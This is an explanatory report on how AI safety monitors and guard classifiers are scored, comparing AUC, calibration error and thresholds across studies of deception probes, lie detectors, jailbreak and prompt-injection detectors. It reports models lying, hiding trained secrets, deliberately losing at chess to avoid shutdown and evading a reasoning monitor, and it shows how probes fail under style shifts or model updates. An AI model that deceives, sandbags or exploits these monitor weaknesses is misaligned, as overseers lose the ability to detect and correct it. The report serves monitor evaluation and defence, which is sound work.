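The next step assumes that every question has two hidden values, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty. Together they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first value is above a threshold, and answers wrongly when the second is above another. The observed refusal and error rates determine the thresholds, and the estimate of ρ is the value that makes the four group sizes most likely. The index is then

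Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

where π is the mathematical constant. Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it had to answer them all. If refusals were unrelated to errors, about 250 of the refused questions would be ones it gets wrong. If the actual number is 333, ρ is 0.5 and the index is 0.48.

To check the method, Pan and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times and scored how likely it was to be right by the share of attempts it answered. The Refusal Index had a correlation of 85% with the AUC of that score, higher than any other metric they tested. The index also takes much less compute, because it needs only two passes. It is fairly stable when prompts make a model more or less cautious. Across four such prompts, its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the refusal rate.

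The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently across tests than simple metrics do. Pan and colleagues compared rankings from eight tests and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.47 for the Refusal Index, 0.86 for the refusal rate and 0.87 for the share of correct answers. After they removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index had the highest agreement, at 0.49. The index therefore seems to measure something separate from accuracy and caution, but a single test may not rank models reliably.

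Like AUC, the Refusal Index doesn't measure whether the model refuses often enough. Three models have almost the same index on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but very different refusal rates.

| Model | Refusal Index | Refused | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.30 | 79% | 6% | 15% |

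GPT-4.1 gives four times as many wrong answers as GLM-4.5, partly because it attempts far more questions. It also gets many more right. Someone who wants to limit false statements would prefer GLM-4.5, but the two models score nearly the same on the index. Pan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the index doesn't depend on the refusal rate, because a prompt can more easily change how often a model refuses than improve its ability to identify hard questions.

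Pan and colleagues also compared three ways to estimate Qwen3-32B's confidence. All three had AUCs above 0.91, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.098 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, 0.039 for a separate model that read its reasoning, and 0.122 for repeated sampling. Pan and colleagues argue that the separate model's low error reflects how well that model was trained, while repeated sampling shows how Qwen3-32B itself behaves and reveals its overconfidence. A low ECE can therefore come from a well-trained estimator even when the model being tested is overconfident.

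These results concern questions the model can't answer, and Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not carry over to safety refusals, where the model shouldn't answer. The second pass would be a particular problem because it would require a model to comply with the harmful requests it had just refused. An evaluator could instead label requests as harmful or harmless and compute an ordinary AUC for how well the model's probability of refusing separates them. But a model that refused 2% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones could still score well.

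## How do monitors for lying and deception fare under each metric?

Monitors for lying and deception usually rank cases very well on material that resembles their training data and much worse on other material. The main studies rely on AUC rather than calibration error or proper scores, so they can't show whether ranking and calibration metrics would lead to different choices of monitor. Some also report results at a fixed threshold, where two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently.

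### How a probe scores an answer

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of choosing the weights. The simpler one subtracts the average activations of honest examples from those of deceptive examples. If each token had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for deceptive examples and (1, 2) for honest ones, the weights would be (2, −1). The average deceptive example would then score 5, the average honest one 0, and a new token with activations (2, 1) would score 3.

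The other method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the two groups. With either method, the probe must combine the scores of many tokens into one. It can use only the last token's score, average all the scores, or learn which tokens to weight most.

A monitor score such as 3 must be converted to a probability before its calibration error can be measured. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUC partly for this reason. Logistic regression scores are centred on zero and the other method's scores are not, so the same threshold means different things for the two methods.

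### How a language model scores a transcript

A language model can also act as the detector. In the AISI study *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro a transcript that included another model's reasoning and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident it was that the other model had lied. They counted ratings of 8 or more as lies, a threshold they chose by judgement without tuning it on data.

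*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic and researchers on its fellowship programme, used two main kinds of prompt. The first is the question "Did you lie?" with the answers A and B, so the probability of the letter A can serve as a score. The second presents the transcript as someone else's and requests a score from 1 to 100, without specifying that a score of 70 should mean a 70% chance of lying.

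A yes-or-no answer fixes the threshold in advance, and the same answer can mean different things from different models. Cooney and colleagues asked three models 160 questions about hidden behaviours that none had been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B confessed 31 times, Qwen 3.6 27B four times and Qwen 3.5 27B once. Comparing the models by their confessions would suggest that Llama was hiding the most, when it was only the most likely to say yes.

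### Apollo Research's probes

The best-known deception probes come from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained the probes on pairs of examples in which the model's reply is the same factual statement, but one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe never gets the end of the statement. It might get only "The blue whale is the", without the "largest" or "smallest" that would make the statement true or false. The probe gets the same words in both versions, so it has to learn what the instruction changed inside the model.

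The Apollo researchers tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers when the threshold was set to flag 1% of unrelated chat replies. The researchers still concluded that this performance was not enough for a robust defence against deception.

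Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in how the released code set that threshold. The probe scores a reply by averaging its tokens' scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead used the value that 1% of individual token scores exceeded across all replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this in their own version, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

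The correction must have raised the threshold, which means the original flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. This is slightly surprising, because averages usually vary less than individual tokens. Perhaps some short replies had high averages but contributed few tokens to the pool. The correction didn't change any scores, so it didn't affect the AUC.

The 1% also applies only to ordinary chat. Honest answers may score higher in situations that invite lying, and Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

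### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, a prompt tells or pressures the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. The models mention the secret in their reasoning but deny it in their answers, which is evidence that they know the denial is false.

The study compares the Apollo probe with two other detectors. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations when it answers yes or no to whether it lied. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the pattern of probabilities in the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects. All three use a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

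| | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On trained lies, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes have the same AUC, but the Apollo probe does barely better than guessing at its threshold. Its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by only 0.04, compared with 0.30 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

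A better threshold must exist for the Apollo probe. If the gap between its true and false positive rates never exceeded j, its AUC could be at most 1/2 + j − j²/2. Its AUC of 0.75 therefore requires a gap of at least 0.29 at some threshold, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. Moving the threshold could recover at least 0.13 of the probe's lost accuracy, but finding the right one would require labelled lies of the new kind.

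The unrelated-questions classifier has the best AUC on prompted lies and the worst on trained ones, so rankings by AUC alone reverse between the two kinds of lie.

GPT-5.5 Pro, a judge that reads the reasoning, did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

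### Similar AUCs at a low false-positive rate

An operator who can accept few false alarms needs to know how much a probe catches when its false positive rate is low. Bajwa and Poesio report this alongside AUC for Llama 3.1 8B probes for deception, high-stakes conversations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The results below are for material unlike the training data.

| Behaviour | Probe | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
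|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Difference of averages, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Deception | Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| High stakes | Difference of averages, all tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% |
| Sycophancy | Difference of averages, last token | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.861 | 5.0% |

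The order reverses for the first two pairs, deception and high-stakes conversations. The deception reversal may well be chance, because the AUC intervals overlap and a 1% false-alarm rate on about 400 honest answers allows only four false alarms. The reversal for high-stakes conversations is more convincing, because the AUC intervals are clearly apart and the test has almost 3,000 conversations. The probe with the worse AUC catches about 80 high-stakes conversations, and the other catches about 35. The sycophancy probes stay in the same order. Their AUCs differ by only 0.018, but the one with the better AUC catches four times as much as the other.

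On deception examples like those in training, three of the five probes had an AUC of 1.000. On new material, the best had 0.722.

### What "to control for miscalibration" achieves

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families, using 12 settings that tempt a model to lie. In one setting, the model plays chess after reading that it will be shut down if its rating is too high, and it sometimes chooses a bad move and defends it. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "did you lie?", training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

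The detectors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts.

The researchers reported AUC instead of accuracy "to control for miscalibration". This is a sound way to find out why the detectors failed, because miscalibration alone would have lowered their accuracy but not their AUC. The AUC was also low, so the detectors had trouble telling new lies from honest answers, which rescaling their scores could not fix.

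Someone who wants to use such a detector can infer little from its AUC about how many lies it will catch at a low false-positive rate. Among detectors with an AUC of 0.75 and a concave ROC curve, the share of lies caught at a false-positive rate of 1% can be anywhere from about 2% to 51%. Monitor C, which had an AUC of 0.75, was close to the top of this range. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC catches about 8%. At an AUC of 0.95, the range is still about 10% to 91%.

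AUC can also hide shifts in a detector's scores between types of lie if the evaluator calculates it separately for each type. For example, a detector might score sycophantic lies at 0.9 and honest answers in the same setting at 0.7, but factual lies at 0.5 and honest answers in the factual setting at 0.3. Its AUC is 1 within each setting, but a threshold of 0.6 flags everything in the first and nothing in the second. If the two settings are equally common, its AUC on the combined data is 0.75. If the evaluator controls for miscalibration, the results no longer show this problem, but the detector's scores still shift between settings.

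*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which studies how models represent different kinds of lie, also uses AUC as its main metric because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It also reports recall at a threshold of 0.5, but leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. These choices are reasonable for research on what a model's activations contain, but they give an operator little help in choosing a detector.

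Wrong labels can distort both ranking and calibration metrics. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers by rules, for example by checking whether the model changed its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only 0.75. If it scored every lie 1 and every honest answer 0, its calibration error would be 0.25.

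The review should have removed many of the errors, but in a check of about ten examples per category, GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100%. Random label errors alone can't explain the detectors' poor results on new types of lies, because the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types with labels from the same process. But they may have learned systematic mistakes in the labels of the familiar types.

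### When the ranking fails

A change in writing style can reduce a deception probe's ranking performance to chance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions that the models were told to answer either honestly or falsely. On ordinary text, AUC was at least 0.998 for every model. The models then answered in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a formal academic. According to a summary of the paper, average AUC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

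Recalibration can't rescue a probe with an AUC near 0.5, because it would give almost every answer a score close to the base rate.

Training the probes on ordinary text and four of the styles raised their average AUCs on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the original probes had missed. But the new styles only changed how answers to the same kind of question were written, so this doesn't show that the probes would recognise a new kind of lie.

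The original AUC of 0.998 is also doubtful as a measure of lying. According to the summary, the models sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie, so 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies. A detector that responded only to actual lies would score those answers the same as honest ones, so its AUC would be about 0.80 to 0.86. The probes' AUC was much higher, which suggests that they were detecting the instruction to lie.

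Natarajan and colleagues tested a deception probe on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo's standard instructions. Its AUC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets but was only 0.374, worse than chance, on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly. Honest answers in that dataset usually scored higher than lies. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.626, but an operator would need labelled lies to know to reverse them.

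Changing the instructions used in training helped more than changing the layer or the training facts. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC on that dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset would give an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the single best probe. The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each winner after seeing its test result. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so these datasets are easy for a probe trained on similar lies.

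### Confidence can survive the loss of accuracy

A safety classifier may remain confident after it stops reliably ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated what might happen when a developer updates a language model but keeps an old safety classifier. Their classifier detects toxic comments, not deception, but it works much like a probe. It applies logistic regression to embeddings, the lists of numbers the model produces for each comment. After training the classifier, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the embeddings without retraining it.

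| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 85% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 1.2% | 22.6% |

The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes. Only 56% of its verdicts with 90% confidence were right.

The logistic regression classifier adds up weighted numbers and labels a comment toxic if the total is above zero. Its confidence is higher the further the total is from zero in either direction. A total of 2 gives 88% confidence. If noise changes the total to −2, the verdict flips but the confidence is still 88%. Confidence stays high because this kind of noise moves many totals across zero without bringing them closer to it on average.

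An operator who watched only average confidence could easily miss the failure. Calibration error and AUC would both reveal it, but both require labels for recent cases. Sahoo and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on newly labelled data whenever the language model changes.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how often this happens. The researchers describe noise of size 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree. But by their formula, noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, which would turn it by roughly 31 degrees. A collapse after such a large change doesn't show that a small model update would break a classifier. The researchers also warn that their noise may not resemble the changes real updates cause. The calibration figures are somewhat inconsistent too, since a caption gives a rise from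 6.1% to 26.9%, but both versions show a large increase.

### What developers publish about deployed safeguards

Developers mostly publish figures on how often their safeguards act. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05% on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't show how much harm gets through, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero.

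Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the two figures describe different safeguards. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but said that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. It said it had deliberately chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable at hacking. That is a choice of threshold, so it doesn't show which classifier ranks requests better.

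Recall alone doesn't show how well a monitor distinguishes evasive cases from others. Forkast, a news site, reported that a monitor reading only the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught less than 11% of cases when the model had been told to evade oversight. Without the false-positive rate, this figure gives only one coordinate of a point on the ROC curve. The monitor may no longer have been able to distinguish the cases, or the evasive reasoning may have lowered all the scores so that few reached the old threshold. In the second case, a lower threshold would help.

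None of these figures is a calibration error or a proper score. They come from only a few announcements and reports, so some developers may publish such a measure in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Developers might leave calibration out because a classifier that only blocks or passes requests doesn't need it. They can use labelled traffic to set a suitable threshold, even if the classifier's scores can't be read as probabilities.

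The threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic explains that the first stage of its two-stage system can tolerate more false positives because it passes flagged exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. A false-positive rate too high for a classifier that refuses requests may therefore be acceptable for one that only triggers a second check.

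## Can poor calibration be repaired, and does the repair last in use?

If calibration is easy to fix later, developers have a good reason to choose monitors by AUC. Fixing calibration may take only a formula with one or two numbers, fitted to some labelled cases, whereas improving ranking usually takes a better monitor. Recalibration cut Monitor A's Brier score from 0.279 to 0.055 without changing how well it told transcripts apart. When AUC and the Brier score favour different monitors, it might then mean only that the one with the higher AUC still needs to be recalibrated.

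This argument is convincing when the labelled cases resemble the traffic. It is weaker when harm is rare, when the inputs are unfamiliar, or when the developer updates the model that a monitor reads.

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single number, T. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", let z be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". The original and repaired probabilities of "unsafe" are

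original: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

repaired: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

If the temperature T is greater than 1, every probability moves towards 0.5. For example, T = 3 reduces the probability from 0.998 to 0.881 when z = 6 and raises it from 0.002 to 0.119 when z = −6.

The developer tries different temperatures on labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on, and keeps the one with the best log score. Suppose z is always 6 or −6, so the guard is 99.8% confident in every verdict, but only 88% of its verdicts are right. The log score is best when the stated confidence is also 88%, which requires a temperature of about 3.

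Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of z or the order of two cases, so AUC and the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The repair is limited, though, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Monitor A gave that score to 820 transcripts, of which only ten were harmful. Half of the transcripts it scored 0.9 were harmful, so A's log score keeps improving as the temperature rises and all its scores approach 0.5. Its Brier score would then approach 0.25, much worse than the 0.09 it would get by giving every transcript the base rate as its score.

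Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, so it can also move all the scores up or down. With a = 2 and b = −4.39, A's score of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and its score of 0.5 becomes 0.012, which are the correct shares of harmful transcripts.

### Repairs on familiar material

Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in *Safety-Flag*. *Safety-Flag* fitted one temperature per model on half of its items and measured ECE on the other half, across 20 random splits.

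| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

OLMo lost its lead, and the differences between the first five models are now about as small as the variation between splits.

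The differences in ranking remained after temperature scaling. If human reviewers take the half of the items that a model is least confident about, the error rate on the other half is 8.4% for Gemma and 24.7% for OLMo, both before and after scaling. A developer who chose OLMo for its ECE would have given up Gemma's lower error rate for a calibration advantage that adjusting a single number, the temperature, could have provided.

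*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports similar success with 18 guard models on ten benchmarks. The models' ECEs initially ranged from 6% to 28%, and repairs such as temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression brought them below 2.5% in most cases.

These repairs only work when scores vary between cases. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. Rescaling with a single temperature reduced the label-only guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of cases a score of zero or one, and no rescaling can separate cases with the same score. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

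A lower ECE also doesn't mean fewer false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two prompt-injection detectors, from about 0.011 to 0.005. But their false-positive rates on difficult harmless prompts stayed at 38% and 47%, because temperature scaling doesn't move scores across the 0.5 decision threshold.

### Repairs on less familiar material

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, audited nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found much smaller improvements. They didn't have separate labelled data for every benchmark, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that temperature throughout.

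They also tried two repairs that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's bias. It then divides the guard's probabilities for real inputs by these. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the guard's average probabilities over many real inputs.

| Average ECE | Prompts | Answers | Jailbreak prompts | Answers to jailbreaks |
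|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 21.1% | 21.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% | 43.9% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% | 54.2% | 17.9% |

These averages are recalculated from each guard's results because some published averages don't match those results. Six of the nine guards classified prompts, and all nine classified answers.

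Temperature scaling barely helped outside the data used to fit it. For the first version of Llama Guard, a temperature fitted on XSTest reduced ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 29.8% to 29.1% on average across the other six sets of ordinary prompts. Fitting the temperature on 100 labelled cases from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and answers, reduced ECE on that dataset's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature reduced it only to 26.0%.

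An ECE of 19.9% is still poor, probably in part because this guard's errors are one-sided. It missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones, so about 33% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong but only 7% of its "unsafe" ones. Temperature scaling lowers confidence in both kinds of verdict in the same way, while Platt scaling could treat them differently. Liu and colleagues also tried only temperatures up to 5, and most of the models in *Safety-Flag* needed higher ones.

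Contextual calibration made five of the six guards better calibrated on ordinary prompts but made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt that WildGuard had given a 1% chance of being unsafe then gets 67%. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless.

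The guards were most overconfident on jailbreak prompts, and none of the repairs brought their average ECE on these prompts below 40%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the answers. On answers to jailbreak prompts, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% when Llama 2 wrote the answers and 49.4% when Solar did. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 8.9% and 46.9%. An operator who replaces the model whose answers a guard checks should therefore recheck the guard's calibration.

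Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *From Detection to Decision* that labels from the intended workload may not be enough to repair calibration either. They fitted temperatures on 2,000 examples and tested prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 others, of which 88.2% were attacks. For Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier made by Meta, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.821 to 0.571 and the Brier score from 0.817 to 0.439. But predicting an 88.2% chance of attack for every example would have given a better Brier score of 0.104. The classifier missed 93% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5, and temperature scaling can't correct those misses because it doesn't move scores across that threshold.

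Temperature scaling also reversed the order of two models by log score. Before the repair, Jev, a model that its developer trained to output calibrated probabilities, had a much better log score than Prompt Guard 2 (1.432 compared with 5.064). The repair improved Prompt Guard 2's log score to 1.104, which was better than Jev's, although Jev had the better AUC (0.871 compared with 0.757). Lan and colleagues deliberately left Jev's probabilities as they were, so the new order partly reflects which model received the repair. For a fair comparison of potential, both models should get the same repair with the same labels.

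### How many labels a repair needs

*Safety-Flag* fitted its temperatures on about 700 items, half of them harmful. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 350,000 transcripts to contain as many harmful cases, and about 100,000 to contain even 100.

Reviewers can find harmful cases faster by reading the highest-scored transcripts. This helps calibrate high scores, but the harmful cases that the scoring missed have low scores. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen low-scored transcripts and find no harm. If the true harm rate among such transcripts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

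That bound can be too loose to be useful. If 1,000 of a million transcripts are harmful, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 950 of them and leaves 50 among the roughly 989,000 transcripts it doesn't flag. But if reviewers label 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find none harmful, the bound still allows almost 990 missed cases, so the operator couldn't rule out that the monitor catches fewer than half. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged transcripts, on average, to find one harmful case.

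The false-positive rate takes far fewer labels to measure than the miss rate, because nearly every random transcript is harmless. An operator can therefore keep false alarms under control by labelling a modest number of transcripts and still know little about misses.

### When the base rate changes

Developers often avoid the shortage of harmful cases by using a test set that is half harmful. They must then correct the probabilities for a lower base rate in use. If b is the base rate in the test and b′ is the base rate in use, the correction is

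new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

where the odds are p/(1 − p). This follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds of harm at a given score equal the odds from the base rate, multiplied by how many times more common that score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. A new base rate changes only the first factor.

If a model is calibrated on a test where half the cases are harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a case is harmful are 9 to 1. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful in use, those odds fall to 9 × (1/999), or about 0.009, which is a probability of 0.9%. A case would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

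Precision also falls when the base rate is lower. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.95/0.96, or 99%, on a balanced test. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its precision is 0.00095/(0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%, although its AUC is the same.

The correction also leaves AUC unchanged, because it multiplies every case's odds by the same factor. Platt scaling can make this correction through the added number b in its formula, which temperature scaling lacks.

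The correction assumes that harmful cases receive the same distribution of scores in use as in the test, and that harmless cases do too. The operator also needs to know the new base rate. If one case in 10,000 is harmful instead of one in 1,000, the corrected probability falls from 0.9% to 0.09%.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points to two methods for handling a change in base rates. Saerens and colleagues adjust a classifier's outputs to the new rates, and Lipton and colleagues use a classifier's predictions to detect and correct the change. But when harm is rare, an estimate based on predictions can easily go wrong. An operator might infer the base rate from the share of traffic the monitor flags, using the monitor's known error rates. If the false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 1.1% without the operator knowing, a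 true base rate of 0.1% will look like 0.2%.

### Carrying a threshold to new data

A team that chooses a threshold from labelled data doesn't need probabilities, but the threshold may also fail on new data. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) gave an early demonstration, using eleven systems that judge whether generated text is faithful to its source. For each of nine datasets, Opitz used the other eight to convert the systems' scores into verdicts.

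The ANLI system had the best average AUC but came second on accuracy. Q2, which was third on AUC, had the highest accuracy, by only one percentage point. Q2 also came first when labels came from the same dataset, so the transfer of thresholds doesn't fully explain its lead.

The failures are clearer on single datasets. On one set of summaries, FactCC had an AUC of 0.759 but an accuracy of only 18.4%. Another system had the same accuracy, probably because both gave every summary the same verdict. Average accuracy across all systems was 64% when they were calibrated with labels from other datasets and 72% with labels from the same dataset. Opitz concludes that AUC is optimistic and roughly matches accuracy only when the calibration data come from the same dataset.

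Jailbreak detectors also raise more false alarms in use than their thresholds were set to allow. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts, depending on the language model. Some of MTK's reference prompts came from the same source as the curated set, which helps explain why prompts from that source received unusually low scores.

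Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to 3.2–5.4%. But average detection across twelve types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The old thresholds had caught more attacks partly because they also flagged many more harmless prompts.

Some attacks went almost undetected despite a high AUC. Against one type that adds a suffix to the request, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of attacks. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. The scores of these attacks were clustered just below the threshold, so a small error in setting the threshold could determine whether the detector caught nearly all of them or very few.

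A threshold can also become wrong when the traffic stays the same and only the model changes. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model it read. The threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate. Across 18 comparisons using 16 public model updates, that rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed these changes.

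Shire and Kim then ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the results to reset the threshold. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The repair needs no new labels, and it works because the updates preserved the ranking. In the simulated drift that Sahoo and colleagues studied, the ranking was lost too, and a new threshold could not have restored that ranking.

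The stored prompts need to resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting the threshold restored the intended rate only when the prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Harmless prompts also can't be used to measure how much harm the probe now catches, and a new threshold doesn't turn the probe's scores into probabilities.

### Routing between cheap and costly guards

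Calibrated scores can help an operator decide which cases need a more expensive check. If a small guard is calibrated, a verdict with 90% confidence has a 10% chance of being wrong. The operator can accept the verdict when that risk is low enough and otherwise pass the case to a larger guard. In *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2-billion-parameter guard passed its uncertain cases to an 8-billion-parameter one. Together they came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy, at 55% lower cost.

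If the operator always defers the least certain 30% of cases, temperature scaling doesn't change which cases those are. Calibration helps when the operator instead sets the cut-off based on risk, particularly if the same cut-off must work on new data.

*UniGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that training can help a confidence threshold work on unfamiliar inputs. The paper set a threshold on development data and applied it to three benchmarks with such inputs, including records of AI agents. The version trained for calibration decided 73% to 78% of cases itself, while the version without this training decided only about 40%. The second version did well on the cases it decided, but mainly because they were few and easy.

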